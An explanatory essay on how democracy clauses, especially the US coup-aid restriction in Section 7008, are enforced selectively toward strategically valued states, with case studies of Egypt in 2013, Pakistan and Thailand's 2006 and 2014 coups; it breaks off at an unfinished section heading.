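# Selective enforcement of democracy clauses toward strategically valued states

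## What a democracy clause is and how selective enforcement can be recognised

A democracy clause is a provision in a law, treaty or charter that makes aid, trade terms or membership depend on democratic government. A government that seizes power by force or otherwise abandons democracy risks losing those benefits. Donor countries put such clauses in their aid laws and trade agreements, and regional organisations put them in their membership rules. Most of the regional clauses appeared after 1989, according to *Institutional design of democratic conditionality in regional organizations* (Closa, 2013).

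Some governments lose aid or membership within days of a coup, while others lose little. The army of Myanmar (Burma) seized power on 1 February 2021. The next day, the US State Department announced that this was a coup under Section 7008, the provision in annual US appropriations acts that bars certain aid to a government after a military coup. Sanctions on the coup's leaders followed on 10 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup in Burma (Myanmar)* (2021). When Egypt's army deposed an elected president in 2013, the State Department issued no finding on whether this was a coup. From the 2014 budget year, Congress made money available for Egypt, with conditions, regardless of other provisions of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025).

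Egypt is a strategically valued state, meaning that the enforcer wants to keep access to its bases, troops, energy, money, location or technology. This raises the suspicion of selective enforcement, which means treating similar breaches differently for reasons the clause does not recognise, such as the offender's usefulness. However, the two coups also differed in other ways, and so did the sums at stake. Judging such a case requires knowing how a democracy clause works and where officials can bend it.

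### The parts of a democracy clause

*Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2020) describes democracy clauses as provisions that make democracy a criterion of membership and allow sanctions against a member that ceases to be democratic. Aid laws apply the same condition to funding. Both kinds of clause need a trigger (the event or condition that activates the clause), a determination (the official finding that the trigger has occurred), a penalty, and conditions for restoring what the state lost.

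The Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted in 2001, sets out a trigger, a decision procedure, a penalty and a way to lift the penalty. The trigger is an unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order, or an unconstitutional alteration of the regime that seriously impairs that order. Any member state or the Secretary General may then ask the Permanent Council to assess the situation. Before member states can suspend a state, a special session of the General Assembly must determine that an interruption has occurred and that diplomacy has failed. The penalty is immediate suspension from the organisation's work, but the suspended state must still meet its obligations. Once the situation "has been resolved", any member state or the Secretary General may propose lifting the suspension.

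Suspension and readmission each need the votes of two thirds of the member states. Because the threshold for suspension counts all members, not only those voting, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A little over a third of the members can therefore protect an offender, and a similar minority can keep a reformed government out. Under Articles 20 and 21 of the charter, no government loses its seat until someone requests a meeting and enough governments vote to suspend it, although Article 19 makes exclusion sound automatic by calling a breach "an insurmountable obstacle" to participation.

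The American restriction gives officials even more discretion, starting with which governments it covers. It applies only when soldiers remove a "duly elected" head of government, a phrase the statute does not define. After the military ousted Niger's president in 2010, the State Department noted that he had extended his rule extrajudicially, which suggested that he no longer qualified. There are good reasons not to defend a leader who has stayed in office that way, but officials decide whether he qualifies after the coup, when they also know what they would lose by finding that the restriction applies.

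Officials must then determine whether the event was a coup, but Section 7008 sets no deadline or format for this determination, so they can avoid making one. In Honduras in 2009, the State Department accepted that the army's arrest and exile of the president was a "coup d'état" but denied that it was a "military coup", citing its endorsement by the legislature and judiciary. (Congress later changed the provision's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état".) In Burkina Faso in 2014, where commanders pressed the president to resign amid protests, American officials spoke of a "popular uprising". Despite this care over wording, using the label "coup" is not what triggers the restriction, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explained after Niger's 2023 coup.

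Regional organisations can move quickly when their members agree. The African Union Peace and Security Council (2025) suspended Madagascar the day after the army took power there on 14 October 2025. But their decisions are political too. In all the organisations that Hellquist and Palestini and their contributors examined, national representatives deliberate and vote on sanctions, and courts play no significant part.

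A determination does not set the size of the penalty. Section 7008 restricts only certain aid to the government itself. It exempts programmes that promote democracy, and Congress has authorised other aid, including humanitarian, health and antiterrorism assistance, despite such restrictions. The Congressional Research Service found that the usual result is a suspension of military assistance. Officials can also impose the penalty without a determination. They suspended aid to Honduras and Niger in line with Section 7008 but declined to invoke it, which left them free to restart some programmes when they chose. In Zimbabwe in 2017 they avoided the word "coup", but other laws already barred the aid in question. A count of formal determinations would wrongly classify all three countries as spared by the United States.

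Deciding when to lift a penalty is just as open to judgement. Under Section 7008, aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. Gabon had a coup in 2023 and regained its eligibility after elections in 2025, while Sudan has been under the restriction since 1989. The African Union suspended Madagascar pending the restoration of constitutional order, and demanded a civilian-led transition and elections "as soon as possible". Its decision named no date by which to judge either the 60-day transition that Madagascar's constitutional court had advised or the two-year transition that the colonel who became president promised.

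### Sudden reversals and standing conditions

Most of these examples involve a reversal trigger, meaning that the clause applies because something changed on a particular day, usually through a coup. Other clauses contain a level condition, a standard of democracy that a state has to meet whether or not anything has changed. Level conditions are most familiar as entry requirements. The European Union screens applicants under its Copenhagen criteria, which Hellquist and Palestini call the most advanced framework of its kind, but it has been very hesitant to suspend the rights of existing members. It also sets a level condition in agreements with outside countries, through an essential elements clause that makes human rights and democratic principles a basis of the agreement.

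A reversal trigger does not apply to a stable autocracy. A monarchy governed by an unelected hereditary ruler has no "duly elected" leader for soldiers to depose, so Section 7008 cannot apply to it, however repressive the government may be. Such a trigger can also protect rulers who won office and then dismantled the means of removing them. Hellquist and Palestini observe that the African Union's early focus on coups shielded autocratic incumbents from sanctions, although its later rules also cover leaders who refuse to leave after losing an election. A civil society leader in Madagascar told the Institute for Security Studies, for *AU suspension of Madagascar raises more questions than answers*, that many young people felt the African Union reacted only to coups and had ignored the boycotted 2023 election and the old government's growing authoritarianism.

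Reversal triggers still have practical advantages. A coup is easier to identify than gradual decline because it has a date and usually a culprit. Identifying gradual decline requires a judgement about courts, elections and the press, and Hellquist and Palestini point out that regional organisations generally lack institutions whose judgement all members would accept. A narrow rule also attracts wider support, because governments that would never agree to have their own elections examined can accept a ban on military coups, which protects them too.

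This difference in design complicates comparisons between countries. *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), a summary from the German research institute GIGA, reports a study by Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman of American and EU sanctions from 1990 to 2010. They found that dramatic violations drew sanctions more often than the steady absence of democracy, and that Western governments seldom punished authoritarian states with which they had good economic ties. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are undemocratic but valuable partners, and neither had a highly publicised coup, so their escape from sanctions does not by itself show which reason mattered more.

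### A test for selective enforcement

Selective enforcement can be recognised by comparing the responses to two similar breaches and checking whether the offender's strategic value explains any difference better than the facts of the breach, the wording of the clause, the enforcer's leverage or the expected harm to the population.

The comparison works best when the same enforcer applies the same clause to both events. While the African Union was suspending Madagascar, the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc whose rotating chair Madagascar then held, sent mediators. The two organisations disagreed, but that does not show that either treats like cases differently. Madagascar and Honduras cannot be compared directly either. In both countries the legislature and the courts approved the change of leader (Madagascar's parliament voted 130 to 1 to impeach the president after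 he fled). The African Union found an unconstitutional change of government in Madagascar and the State Department declined to find a "military coup" in Honduras, but they were applying different rules.

Officials may respond differently to similar events because they are unsure what happened. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, studied how regional organisations responded to electoral misconduct in Latin America and the post-communist countries, and identified uncertainty about the violation and competing geopolitical interests as obstacles to enforcement. Election observers made enforcement more likely. Some hesitation therefore comes from real doubt, which should shrink as evidence accumulates. If officials still hesitate when the evidence is clear, the reason may be the wording of the clause. If the clause does not cover the event, the fault lies with those who wrote it, and officials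 who follow it are not being selective.

Leverage is harder to separate from strategic value. A large aid programme gives the enforcer something to withhold, but it often exists because the enforcer wants something in return. The enforcer can therefore have the most to lose from penalising the countries where a penalty might be most effective. Officials may sincerely believe that cutting off a partner would end their influence without bringing back the elected government. That belief is more credible if they take the same view of countries they do not need.

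What an enforcer exempts from penalties can also indicate its motive. If it holds back out of concern for the population, it should let food and medicine continue while stopping arms deliveries. If it wants to preserve a military partnership, it should cut weapons, training and access to bases last. This inference is imperfect, because weapons may protect civilians from an insurgency, but it is better than relying on what officials say about their motives. If a government becomes more useful and its penalties then ease without any move back towards democracy, strategic value is also the likelier explanation.

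Myanmar and Egypt are a reasonable pair to start with, since the State Department was applying the same provision to both and in each country the army had removed elected leaders. The department made its determination on Myanmar in a day and never made one on Egypt. But *US to review all Myanmar assistance in wake of coup*, a report by the international development news service Devex, quotes a State Department official as saying that "very little" American aid went directly to Myanmar's government. With so little aid at stake, the speed of that decision is weak evidence of how the department behaves when a finding would disturb a relationship it depends on. Egypt's coup also came amid mass protests, which gave officials a factual argument that deserves separate examination.

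### Hypocrisy, open exceptions and double standards

Governments that complain about uneven treatment usually speak of "double standards", a phrase they use for several different grievances. In *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards*, the Harvard legal researcher Lewis (2025) reviewed more than 900 statements that states made in the UN General Assembly between 2000 and late 2024. His working definition of such an allegation is a claim that similarly situated actors, actions or circumstances are treated unequally, which the speaker asserts "to lack a principled basis". This is close to the test above, which also requires similar cases and no good reason for treating them differently. But Lewis deliberately does not judge whether the allegations are true.

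He does sort the terms by function. "Selectivity" and "inconsistency" describe a practice, "politicization" and "hegemony" suggest a cause for it, and "hypocrisy" and "discrimination" express disapproval. The distinction matters because hypocrisy and selective enforcement can occur separately. An organisation of autocrats that suspended every member that had a coup could be called hypocritical, even though it enforced its rule consistently. The Arab League comes close to being another example. Most of its members are authoritarian, yet in 2011 it imposed sanctions on Syria and Libya, without the unanimity its own rules required. Hellquist and Palestini, drawing on work by Maria Debre, attribute the decision to the Gulf monarchies' interest in their own survival. The decision can be called hypocritical, but it was not selective enforcement of a democracy clause, because the League has none.

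Lewis also distinguishes four kinds of claim. A state may criticise others for failing to honour a principle, treat a particular decision as a sign of bias, blame the structure of the legal system, or allege that powerful states use the law as a pretext. A comparison of two coups is most relevant to claims about particular decisions. The objection that coup clauses do not penalise monarchies is structural, so even fully consistent enforcement would not resolve it.

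Many of the states that make these allegations have an interest in making them. In October 2013, three months after its own coup, Egypt called for equality before the law "with no double standards" while speaking for the African Group in the General Assembly's legal committee. Lewis rightly warns against presuming bad faith on such grounds, because a government with a poor record can still describe another's record accurately.

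Openly stated exceptions need separate treatment. Since the 2023 budget year, the US Secretary of State has had a waiver, a legal power to continue a benefit even though the trigger has occurred. To use it, the Secretary must certify to Congress that the aid serves US national security. Congress added the waiver to "improve consistency and transparency". The State Department first used it in 2024, to give Gabon maritime security assistance. Because the law now recognises strategic value as a reason to continue aid, this was not selective enforcement in the sense defined above. American officials had no such waiver when Egypt's army acted in 2013. The department would still be enforcing the law selectively if it granted waivers to some governments and refused them to others with an equally good security case.

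## Egypt in 2013: the United States declines to say whether there was a coup

When Egypt's army deposed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, American law contained no waiver for coups. President Barack Obama's administration wanted to keep financing that army, and Congress's wording of Section 7008 allowed it to do so by declining to say whether a coup had taken place.

### How Section 7008 works

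Congress first wrote the coup clause for El Salvador alone. Members feared a coup there, so the foreign aid act for fiscal year 1985 would cut off money to the country if its military deposed the elected president. A year later, Congress extended the rule to every country with a "duly elected" head of government. According to the Congressional Research Service, every foreign aid appropriations act since then has contained some version of it. Congress must renew the clause in each act and has changed its wording several times.

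One of those changes bears directly on Egypt. The older text covered only a "military coup" or decree, but in the act for the 2012 budget year Congress added coups in which the military "plays a decisive role", as Jahangiri and Aziz (2013) explain in their Middle East Institute analysis, *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster*. The restriction therefore applies even when an army acts alongside politicians, judges or demonstrators, provided its own part was decisive.

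After such a coup, the clause bars direct assistance to the government from four parts of the aid budget: bilateral economic aid, security assistance (including grants for buying weapons), multilateral aid, and export and investment support. The clause does not mention the Defense Department's separate budget, but the department's programmes for training and equipping foreign forces generally stop too, because Congress has forbidden them to provide help that any other law prohibits. Congress can override the clause by making money available to a named country "notwithstanding" other laws.

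The law prohibits aid to any government whose elected head the military has deposed, and does not require a certification to Congress for the prohibition to apply. The Secretary of State must make one only before resuming aid or using the waiver that Congress later added.

This omission lets officials argue that the law never obliges them to decide whether a coup occurred. Critics can reply that the ban applies without such a decision, so payments become unlawful as soon as the facts meet its terms. In practice, the officials' reading has a large advantage because they both interpret the clause and control the payments.

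The waiver was meant to make that kind of avoidance less tempting. Officials can apply it to individual programmes after consulting other agencies and notifying Congress, so they can acknowledge a coup and still protect the aid they consider essential. The Congressional Research Service (2023) asked whether the new option would lead to "more forthright designation of coups". The waiver's use for Gabon is encouraging, but the State Department had also made its finding on Myanmar when no waiver was available.

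Congress has kept the clause. A spending bill that the House passed in January 2026 contained both the prohibition and the waiver, according to the text published by Congress. The final act became law on 3 February 2026, and the campaign group ONE's summary of it, *NSRP FY26 Congressional Requirements*, includes the prohibition. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American policymakers, still advised them to consider whether Section 7008 applied and whether to waive it.

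The table lists the coups for which the restriction was in force at some time between 2009 and September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Country | Year of coup | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 1989 | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1999 | After elections in 2011 |
| Fiji | 2006 | After elections in 2014 |
| Mauritania | 2008 | After elections in 2009 |
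| Madagascar | 2009 | After elections in 2014 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2012 | After elections in 2014 |
| Mali | 2012 | After elections in 2013 |
| Thailand | 2014 | After elections in 2019 |
| Mali | 2020 | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Myanmar | 2021 | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Guinea | 2021 | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | 2022 | Still in force in September 2025 |
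| Niger | 2023 | Still in force in September 2025 |
| Gabon | 2023 | After elections in 2025 |

Egypt is missing from this list, as are Honduras (2009), Niger (2010), Burkina Faso (2014) and Zimbabwe (2017). The State Department also did not invoke the clause for Algeria in 2019, where the president resigned after the army chief called for his impeachment, or for Chad in 2021, where a military council took over after the president died in battle. In most of these cases officials could point to a complication, such as a resignation or a president who had stayed past the end of his term. But Morsi had won an election only a year earlier and had not resigned.

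### Three weeks of review and no finding

Morsi belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest Islamist movement. Millions of people demonstrated against him between 30 June and 3 July 2013. The army, under the defence minister Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, then removed him, suspended the constitution and made the head of the constitutional court interim president. It held Morsi incommunicado at an undisclosed location.

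The administration spent three weeks reviewing whether there had been a coup. On 25 July news organisations reported that it would not make a determination, and Deputy Secretary of State William Burns told Congress the same. He argued that the law did not require a determination and that making one would not serve American interests. State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki repeated both points publicly on 26 July, saying "it is not in our national interest to make such a determination", Newsday reported. According to The Jerusalem Post, she added that a team of lawyers had approved the policy and that the administration did not plan to return to the question.

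Jahangiri and Aziz call this refusal unprecedented. The State Department had avoided applying the clause before, in Honduras and in Niger in 2010, but in those cases it had offered an interpretation of events that supposedly took them outside the law, and it had suspended aid anyway. In Egypt it offered no interpretation, and most of the aid continued. They thought the administration might merely be waiting, as it had for three months in Honduras, to see whether the interim civilian government really governed, but the administration never issued a finding.

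### What the United States withheld

Egypt was due to receive about $1.5 billion a year in US aid, of which $1.3 billion was military. Only Israel received more. As a first penalty, the administration stopped the delivery of four F-16 fighter jets in late July, citing the current situation in Egypt, but it left the wider aid programme alone.

On 14 August, Egyptian security forces cleared two protest camps of Morsi's supporters in Cairo and killed at least 800 people. Obama cancelled a joint military exercise the next day. On 9 October the State Department announced a broader hold on F-16s, Apache helicopters, Harpoon missiles, kits for M1A1 tanks and $260 million in cash for the government, until there was credible progress towards an elected civilian government. The United States continued to provide training, spare parts, health and education programmes, and aid for counterterrorism, border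 security and the Sinai peninsula, where the Egyptian army was fighting an insurgency.

In January 2014, Congress passed a spending act that allowed aid to Egypt despite the coup restriction, on conditions that included keeping the peace treaty with Israel and taking steps towards democracy. The act gave the administration explicit authority to provide the aid, so any breach of Section 7008 lasted about six months. The administration released ten Apache helicopters during 2014 for use against militants in Sinai.

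Obama lifted the hold on the remaining weapons on 31 March 2015, nearly eighteen months after it began. He told Sisi, by then president, that the United States would deliver 12 F-16s, 20 missiles and up to 125 tank kits, and that he would keep asking Congress for $1.3 billion a year in military aid. The four jets stopped in July 2013 were delayed by about two years. The hold postponed large deliveries but did not reduce the annual military grant.

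Officials released the weapons although Egypt had not met the democratic condition they had set. The State Department told Congress in May 2015 that the overall direction of rights and democracy had been negative, but justified the aid on national security grounds. The department had protected programmes for ordinary Egyptians throughout, which suggests some concern for the population. But it had also protected the parts of military aid that kept the two armies working together, and withheld the prestigious weapons that the armies could most easily do without for a year or two.

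### The administration's reasons

American aid to Egypt on this scale began with the 1979 Egypt-Israel peace treaty. Egypt took a considerable political risk as the first Arab state to make peace with Israel, and the aid helped persuade it to do so. Jahangiri and Aziz warned that restricting the military portion might weaken Egypt's willingness to honour the treaty in full. Egypt also lets American military aircraft cross its territory and gives American warships quick passage through the Suez Canal. American allies in the region worried about a cut, and The Jerusalem Post found that most members of Congress did too.

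Officials also hoped to influence what the generals did next. After the coup, Egypt had no parliament or elected president, and the public had turned against the United States, so the army was the main institution through which Washington could still work. If the administration had broken with the army, it might have lost its best way to urge restraint and early elections.

The clause gave officials another reason to avoid a coup determination. Without a waiver, a determination would have stopped the restricted aid until an elected government took office. Officials could not have eased the penalty to reward the release of prisoners, for example, or tightened it after a massacre. By avoiding a determination, they could choose which deliveries to hold back and change that choice later. They used this flexibility when they imposed the October hold.

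The Council on Foreign Relations guide warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into an accomplished fact, while declaring it late or never can look like acceptance. The first risk is a good reason to wait several days while the elected leader might still return, but a much weaker defence of the announcement on 26 July. By then Morsi had been in detention for three weeks, and the administration was ruling out a finding altogether.

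Military contracts gave the United States another reason to continue aid, though officials did not cite it in 2013. Under cash flow financing, Egypt could order American weapons years in advance, on the assumption that Congress would keep approving the grants to pay for them. If the grants stopped, the American government would have to compensate the manufacturers. When Secretary of State Hillary Clinton waived human rights conditions on Egypt's aid in March 2012, the Pentagon faced an estimated $2 billion in penalties if it broke these contracts, Jahangiri and Aziz report. That was more than a year of aid. A cut would have been expensive for Egypt too, since by some estimates American aid covered 80 percent or more of its military's procurement costs.

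Of these reasons, only the protests could bear on whether the trigger had occurred. Morsi's opponents compared his removal with the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, when the army refused to fire on crowds and pressed him to leave. They said the army had carried out the people's wishes both times. The Muslim Brotherhood answered that the army had spent months planning Morsi's removal with opposition politicians and loyalists of the old regime.

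The comparison with 2011 does not help much under Section 7008, because the clause protects only elected leaders and Morsi was Egypt's first democratically elected president. The military can also play a decisive role amid large protests. Demonstrators created the crisis, but soldiers removed the president and detained him. An official who sincerely believed that the protests took the case outside the law could have formally found that no coup had occurred. The administration did not do this, and Newsday observed that such a finding would have contradicted uncontested facts.

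Mali offers a closer comparison than Myanmar. Soldiers there overthrew an elected president in March 2012, little more than a year before Morsi's fall. The same administration applied the same clause, stopping security assistance but continuing humanitarian and food aid. Mali also mattered to the United States, because al-Qaeda's allies were gaining ground in its north. It had seen no protests on Egypt's scale, but Egypt's protests do not explain why officials refused to make any finding. Psaki cited the national interest, which was not a ground under Section 7008 in 2013. On that evidence, the United States enforced the clause selectively in Egypt's favour, even though its fears about the consequences of cutting aid were reasonable.

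### Abrams's objection: an optional law

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *About That Coup*, Elliott Abrams, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, accepted that there were good reasons to keep aiding Egypt but thought the administration should have asked Congress at once for a waiver or an amendment. The law makes no exception for the overthrow of an elected president who has become unpopular or governed badly. Abrams also disliked the law's inflexibility and gave Mali as an example of a country that Washington might need to help after a coup.

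Abrams expected the damage to spread to other laws. American statutes also bar aid to governments that commit gross and consistent violations of human rights, and several of these laws depend on officials acknowledging what has happened. He argued that every such law becomes discretionary if a senior official can avoid the consequences by saying that no formal determination is required. Diplomats could then no longer warn a foreign government that abuses would automatically lead to a suspension of aid, or tell it after a suspension that the law had left them no choice.

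The Council on Foreign Relations' *Egypt, Obama, Coups, and Law*, written almost four months after the coup, applied this argument to deterrence. A diplomat who threatened future plotters with an aid cut-off could expect them to point to Egypt. This is a real drawback of avoiding a finding. An openly legislated exception might have reduced it, because officials who merely decline to answer give plotters elsewhere no indication of where the exception ends.

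The later record supports only part of his argument. The table above includes seven coups after Egypt's, so the clause remained in use. The government penalised Niger, an important counterterrorism partner, although it waited from July until October 2023 to make its determination, as *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'État* notes. But the clause had not been automatic before 2013 either. The Honduran and earlier Nigerien cases had already shown foreign governments that American lawyers could find a way around it, and Egypt showed that officials could do so without even interpreting the facts.

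It is not known whether Egypt's case encouraged any coup plotters. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service was still asking what effect Section 7008 had on deterring coups and how to measure it. Plotters have many motives, and people who risk execution if they fail may give little weight to the threat of losing American aid. Abrams has a stronger argument when he says the administration weakened a legal restraint on itself, because officials found that they could keep paying aid while refusing to say whether Congress's rule applied.

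### Pakistan and the alternative of an open exception

The alternative Abrams recommended had a precedent. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in October 1999, and the United States suspended aid under the coup clause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in neighbouring Afghanistan. Musharraf was still in power and democracy had not returned.

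The Bush administration asked Congress for permission to resume assistance to Pakistan. An act of 27 October 2001, passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, allowed the president to waive the coup restriction for Pakistan if he judged this important to American efforts against international terrorism. Pakistan still had the same government, so its increased strategic value explains the decision.

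Pakistan received special treatment, as Egypt did later, and Pakistani democrats had no more reason than Egyptian ones to be pleased with it. But in Pakistan's case the administration first applied the clause, and when it wanted an exception, Congress voted for one in a public law that named the country and the reason. Generals elsewhere could see that the ban still applied to them unless Congress decided otherwise, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for their votes.

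The comparison with Pakistan is limited because Pakistan was already under American sanctions over its nuclear weapons programme when Musharraf took power, so the coup clause had relatively little aid left to stop. By 2001 the suspension had lasted two years, and Congress was deciding whether to restore the relationship. Newsday pointed out that in July 2013 the administration would have had to interrupt a large programme and then trust Congress to restore it quickly. Egypt might have seen even a short suspension as a break in relations, and the contracts with arms manufacturers would have been in doubt.

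These difficulties do not fully explain the choice. Majorities of both parties in Congress wanted aid to continue, so a request for an exception would have had a good chance of passing, and the administration could have made one during its review. Psaki would not say why it had rejected this option. By late October, according to Abrams, officials had begun to accept that they needed legislation, and the January 2014 act gave Egypt an open exception. By then, other governments had already seen the administration refuse to make a finding.

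### Did the aid buy influence?

Staying engaged, which was part of the administration's case for keeping the aid, achieved little in Egypt's domestic politics. American envoys and defence officials urged the generals to avoid bloodshed in the summer of 2013, but the killings of 14 August followed. The authorities outlawed the Muslim Brotherhood and imprisoned thousands of its supporters. Sisi won the presidency in May 2014 with about 97 percent of the vote, and constitutional amendments in 2019 allowed him to stay in office until 2030. The State Department itself has in recent years cited credible reports of torture and arbitrary arrest in Egypt.

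A full suspension might not have worked any better. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised Egypt $12 billion soon after the coup, eight times the annual American aid package. Egypt also looked for other arms suppliers, and agreed to buy 24 fighter jets from France in February 2015, while the American hold was still in place. The generals regarded the Muslim Brotherhood as a threat to their survival, so they were very unlikely to restore Morsi in exchange for American weapons.

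Still, the partial hold is a poor test of what a full suspension could have done. Throughout the hold, the United States kept supplying the parts and maintenance that the Egyptian army relied on and could not quickly get elsewhere. Egypt's leaders also had good reason to doubt that the penalties would last, and such doubt leaves a threat with little leverage, however much aid is at stake. Successive administrations had threatened to enforce conditions on Egypt's aid without doing so, and Jahangiri and Aziz thought the army was unlikely to be surprised when the United States again put security first.

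The aid has a better record if its purpose was cooperation abroad. The treaty with Israel has held, and Egypt has remained useful to Washington as a mediator. *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid* (Price and Lee, 1 October 2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had released money previously withheld over Egypt's human rights record, citing Egypt's "helpful role" in the war with Iran, where it has been a key mediator. The Biden administration issued a similar waiver in September 2024, citing Egypt's help in efforts to end the war in Gaza. Both waivers apply to human rights conditions separate from Section 7008, and administrations of both parties now grant such waivers routinely.

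It is difficult to know how much of this cooperation the United States has bought. Egypt might have mediated without American money, since it shares a border with Gaza and has its own reasons to avoid war with Israel. But the waivers show that Egypt can get aid released by being useful in a regional crisis, without first improving its treatment of its own citizens. Each government therefore has influence over the other, and Egypt's government has learned which American requests it can safely refuse.

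## Thailand in 2006 and 2014: aid suspended, alliance kept

Thailand has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1954. The Thai army overthrew civilian governments in September 2006 and May 2014. Both times, the State Department applied the coup clause and suspended military aid until it could certify that an elected government had taken office. But the United States maintained the alliance, including joint exercises and access to Thai bases.

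The US military refuelled aircraft at Thailand's Utapao airbase during its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and directed relief flights from there after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. *Thailand*, a July 2015 Congressional Research Service report, describes access to the base as vital. The United States still suspended aid to Thailand in 2006 and 2014, so officials do not spare every country they need.

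### The 2006 coup

The army commander, Sonthi Boonyaratglin, overthrew Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra on 19 September 2006. Thaksin had won a large majority in 2005, but a court had annulled the April 2006 election, which the opposition boycotted, and he was governing as a caretaker until a new vote due in November. The State Department suspended aid nine days after the coup under the clause then numbered Section 508, although it could have questioned whether Thaksin was still "duly elected", as it later did with Niger's president.

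Officials first put the suspended military aid at $24 million. Fox News' *U.S. Suspends $24M in Military Help for Thailand* listed $16.3 million for counterterrorism training and equipment, $4.1 million to finance arms purchases, $3.9 million for peacekeeping forces and $130,000 for other military training. *Thailand*, a report for Congress (Chanlett-Avery, 2009), gave a total of more than $29 million. Health programmes continued, as did some security work that officials considered in the American interest, such as efforts against weapons of mass destruction. The United States also broke off free trade talks begun in 2004 and had not resumed them by mid-2015.

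Before the junta held an election in December 2007, its appointees wrote a new constitution, and a tribunal it had appointed dissolved Thaksin's party and banned him and 110 party executives from politics for five years. His supporters formed another party and still won. Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte certified on 6 February 2008 that a democratically elected government had taken office. According to BusinessGhana's *U.S. resumes military aid to Thailand*, the new cabinet took its oath the same day. The certification was easy to defend because the coup's opponents were now in power.

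Many observers nevertheless thought the American response was mild. The Congressional Research Service's *Political Turmoil in Thailand and U.S. Interests* (2009) noted that many American officers and diplomats were wary of Thaksin's leadership style and more familiar with the establishment that had removed him. They appeared to want good relations with that establishment despite the coup.

### The 2014 coup

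General Prayuth Chan-ocha seized power on 22 May 2014, after months of protests and violence in which 28 people died. The Constitutional Court had already removed the elected prime minister, Thaksin's sister Yingluck Shinawatra, so the army deposed an acting prime minister. American officials did not try to get around the clause by saying that the army had not deposed a "duly elected" leader, or by accepting the generals' claim that they were ending a violent deadlock, though they could have done either.

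The State Department froze $3.5 million in aid less than 36 hours after the 2014 coup, according to Stohl, Dick and Klincke of the Stimson Center. When a reporter asked the department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, whether she could say the word "coup", she replied, "Sure, we can. Coup, coup, coup," Human Rights Watch later recalled. The Pentagon stopped a naval exercise already under way and cancelled visits by senior officers. In *Coup Leads U.S. to Curtail Thai Military Engagements*, Garamone (2014) quotes the Pentagon's press secretary as saying that American principles and law required a review of military ties.

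A month later Scot Marciel, a senior State Department official for East Asia, told a congressional committee that the suspension had grown to more than $4.7 million, "as required by law". Thailand received $10.5 million a year, according to Rappler (2014), so roughly half was suspended. The Congressional Research Service's *Thailand* (2014) gives the suspended sum as $10.5 million, but its 2015 report uses the lower figure. The newly suspended programmes included firearms training for the Thai police and a study trip for senior officers. Emergency food aid, help for refugees, health programmes and the Peace Corps were exempt.

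Marciel (2014) also explained, in testimony the Pentagon published as *The U.S.-Thai Relationship*, why officials were treating this coup more severely than the last. They had hoped that the generals would hand over power fairly quickly, as in 2006, but the new junta was more repressive and likely to stay longer. It had detained or intimidated hundreds of politicians, academics, journalists and protesters. Marciel told the committee that "business as usual" was therefore impossible. He added that the United States remained committed to its friendship with Thailand, "including the military", and hoped to strengthen the alliance over the long term.

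### The Cobra Gold exercises

Cobra Gold is a multinational exercise that Thailand and the United States host every year, and one of the largest in Asia. The coup clause restricts aid but not exercises, so officials could hold, shrink or move it. In 2014 the chairman of the House subcommittee on Asia suggested moving the next one to Darwin in Australia, and Marciel said the administration would look at the question closely. The administration kept the exercise in Thailand but sent a smaller force. The 2015 exercise had no amphibious landing, and the American part was limited to humanitarian assistance and disaster relief, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Wanting It Both Ways, Principled and Practical*.

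Relations began to warm in 2017. Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, attended the opening of the Cobra Gold military exercise that February and planned to meet Prayuth. Human Rights Watch warned that Thai officials were presenting his visit as acceptance of the junta's indefinite rule. Phaicharoen (2018) reported in *Co-Hosts Thailand and US Welcome 27 Other Nations to Cobra Gold* that the United States sent about 6,800 personnel to the exercise a year later, almost twice as many as in the years just after the coup.

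| Year | US personnel | Situation in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 2,000 | Junta in power, US military aid suspended |
| 2014 | 4,300 | Elected government, three months before the coup |
| 2015 | 3,600 | Junta in power, US military aid suspended |
| 2016 | About 3,600 | Junta in power, US military aid suspended |
| 2018 | About 6,800 | Junta in power, US military aid suspended |
| 2022 | Fewer than 1,300 | Aid restored, exercise reduced by the pandemic |
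| 2023 | 3,800 to more than 6,000 | Aid restored, pandemic cuts over |

The counts are not fully comparable. The 2018 figure includes personnel at sea, and Phaicharoen puts the level before the coup at about 9,000. For 2023, Military Times' *Thailand, US resume Cobra Gold exercises at full scale* (2023) gives the lower number, while an American defence attaché gave the higher one in Radio Free Asia's *US to send most troops in a decade to join Cobra Gold 2023* (2023). The return to full scale in 2023 followed cuts unrelated to the coup. The reduction made in response to the coup had largely ended by 2018, when the junta was still in power.

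Less than three weeks before the 2018 exercise, the Thai government postponed the promised election again, from November 2018 to early 2019. The Thai military chief said that the larger American contingent had nothing to do with politics and that numbers depended on budgets and other operations. That may be partly true, but the Obama administration had reduced the exercise because of the coup, and the Trump administration enlarged it before the junta had held the promised election. Officials had eased a voluntary penalty without a return to democracy, though this was not selective enforcement of Section 7008, which was still blocking aid.

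### Did the 2019 election justify restoring aid?

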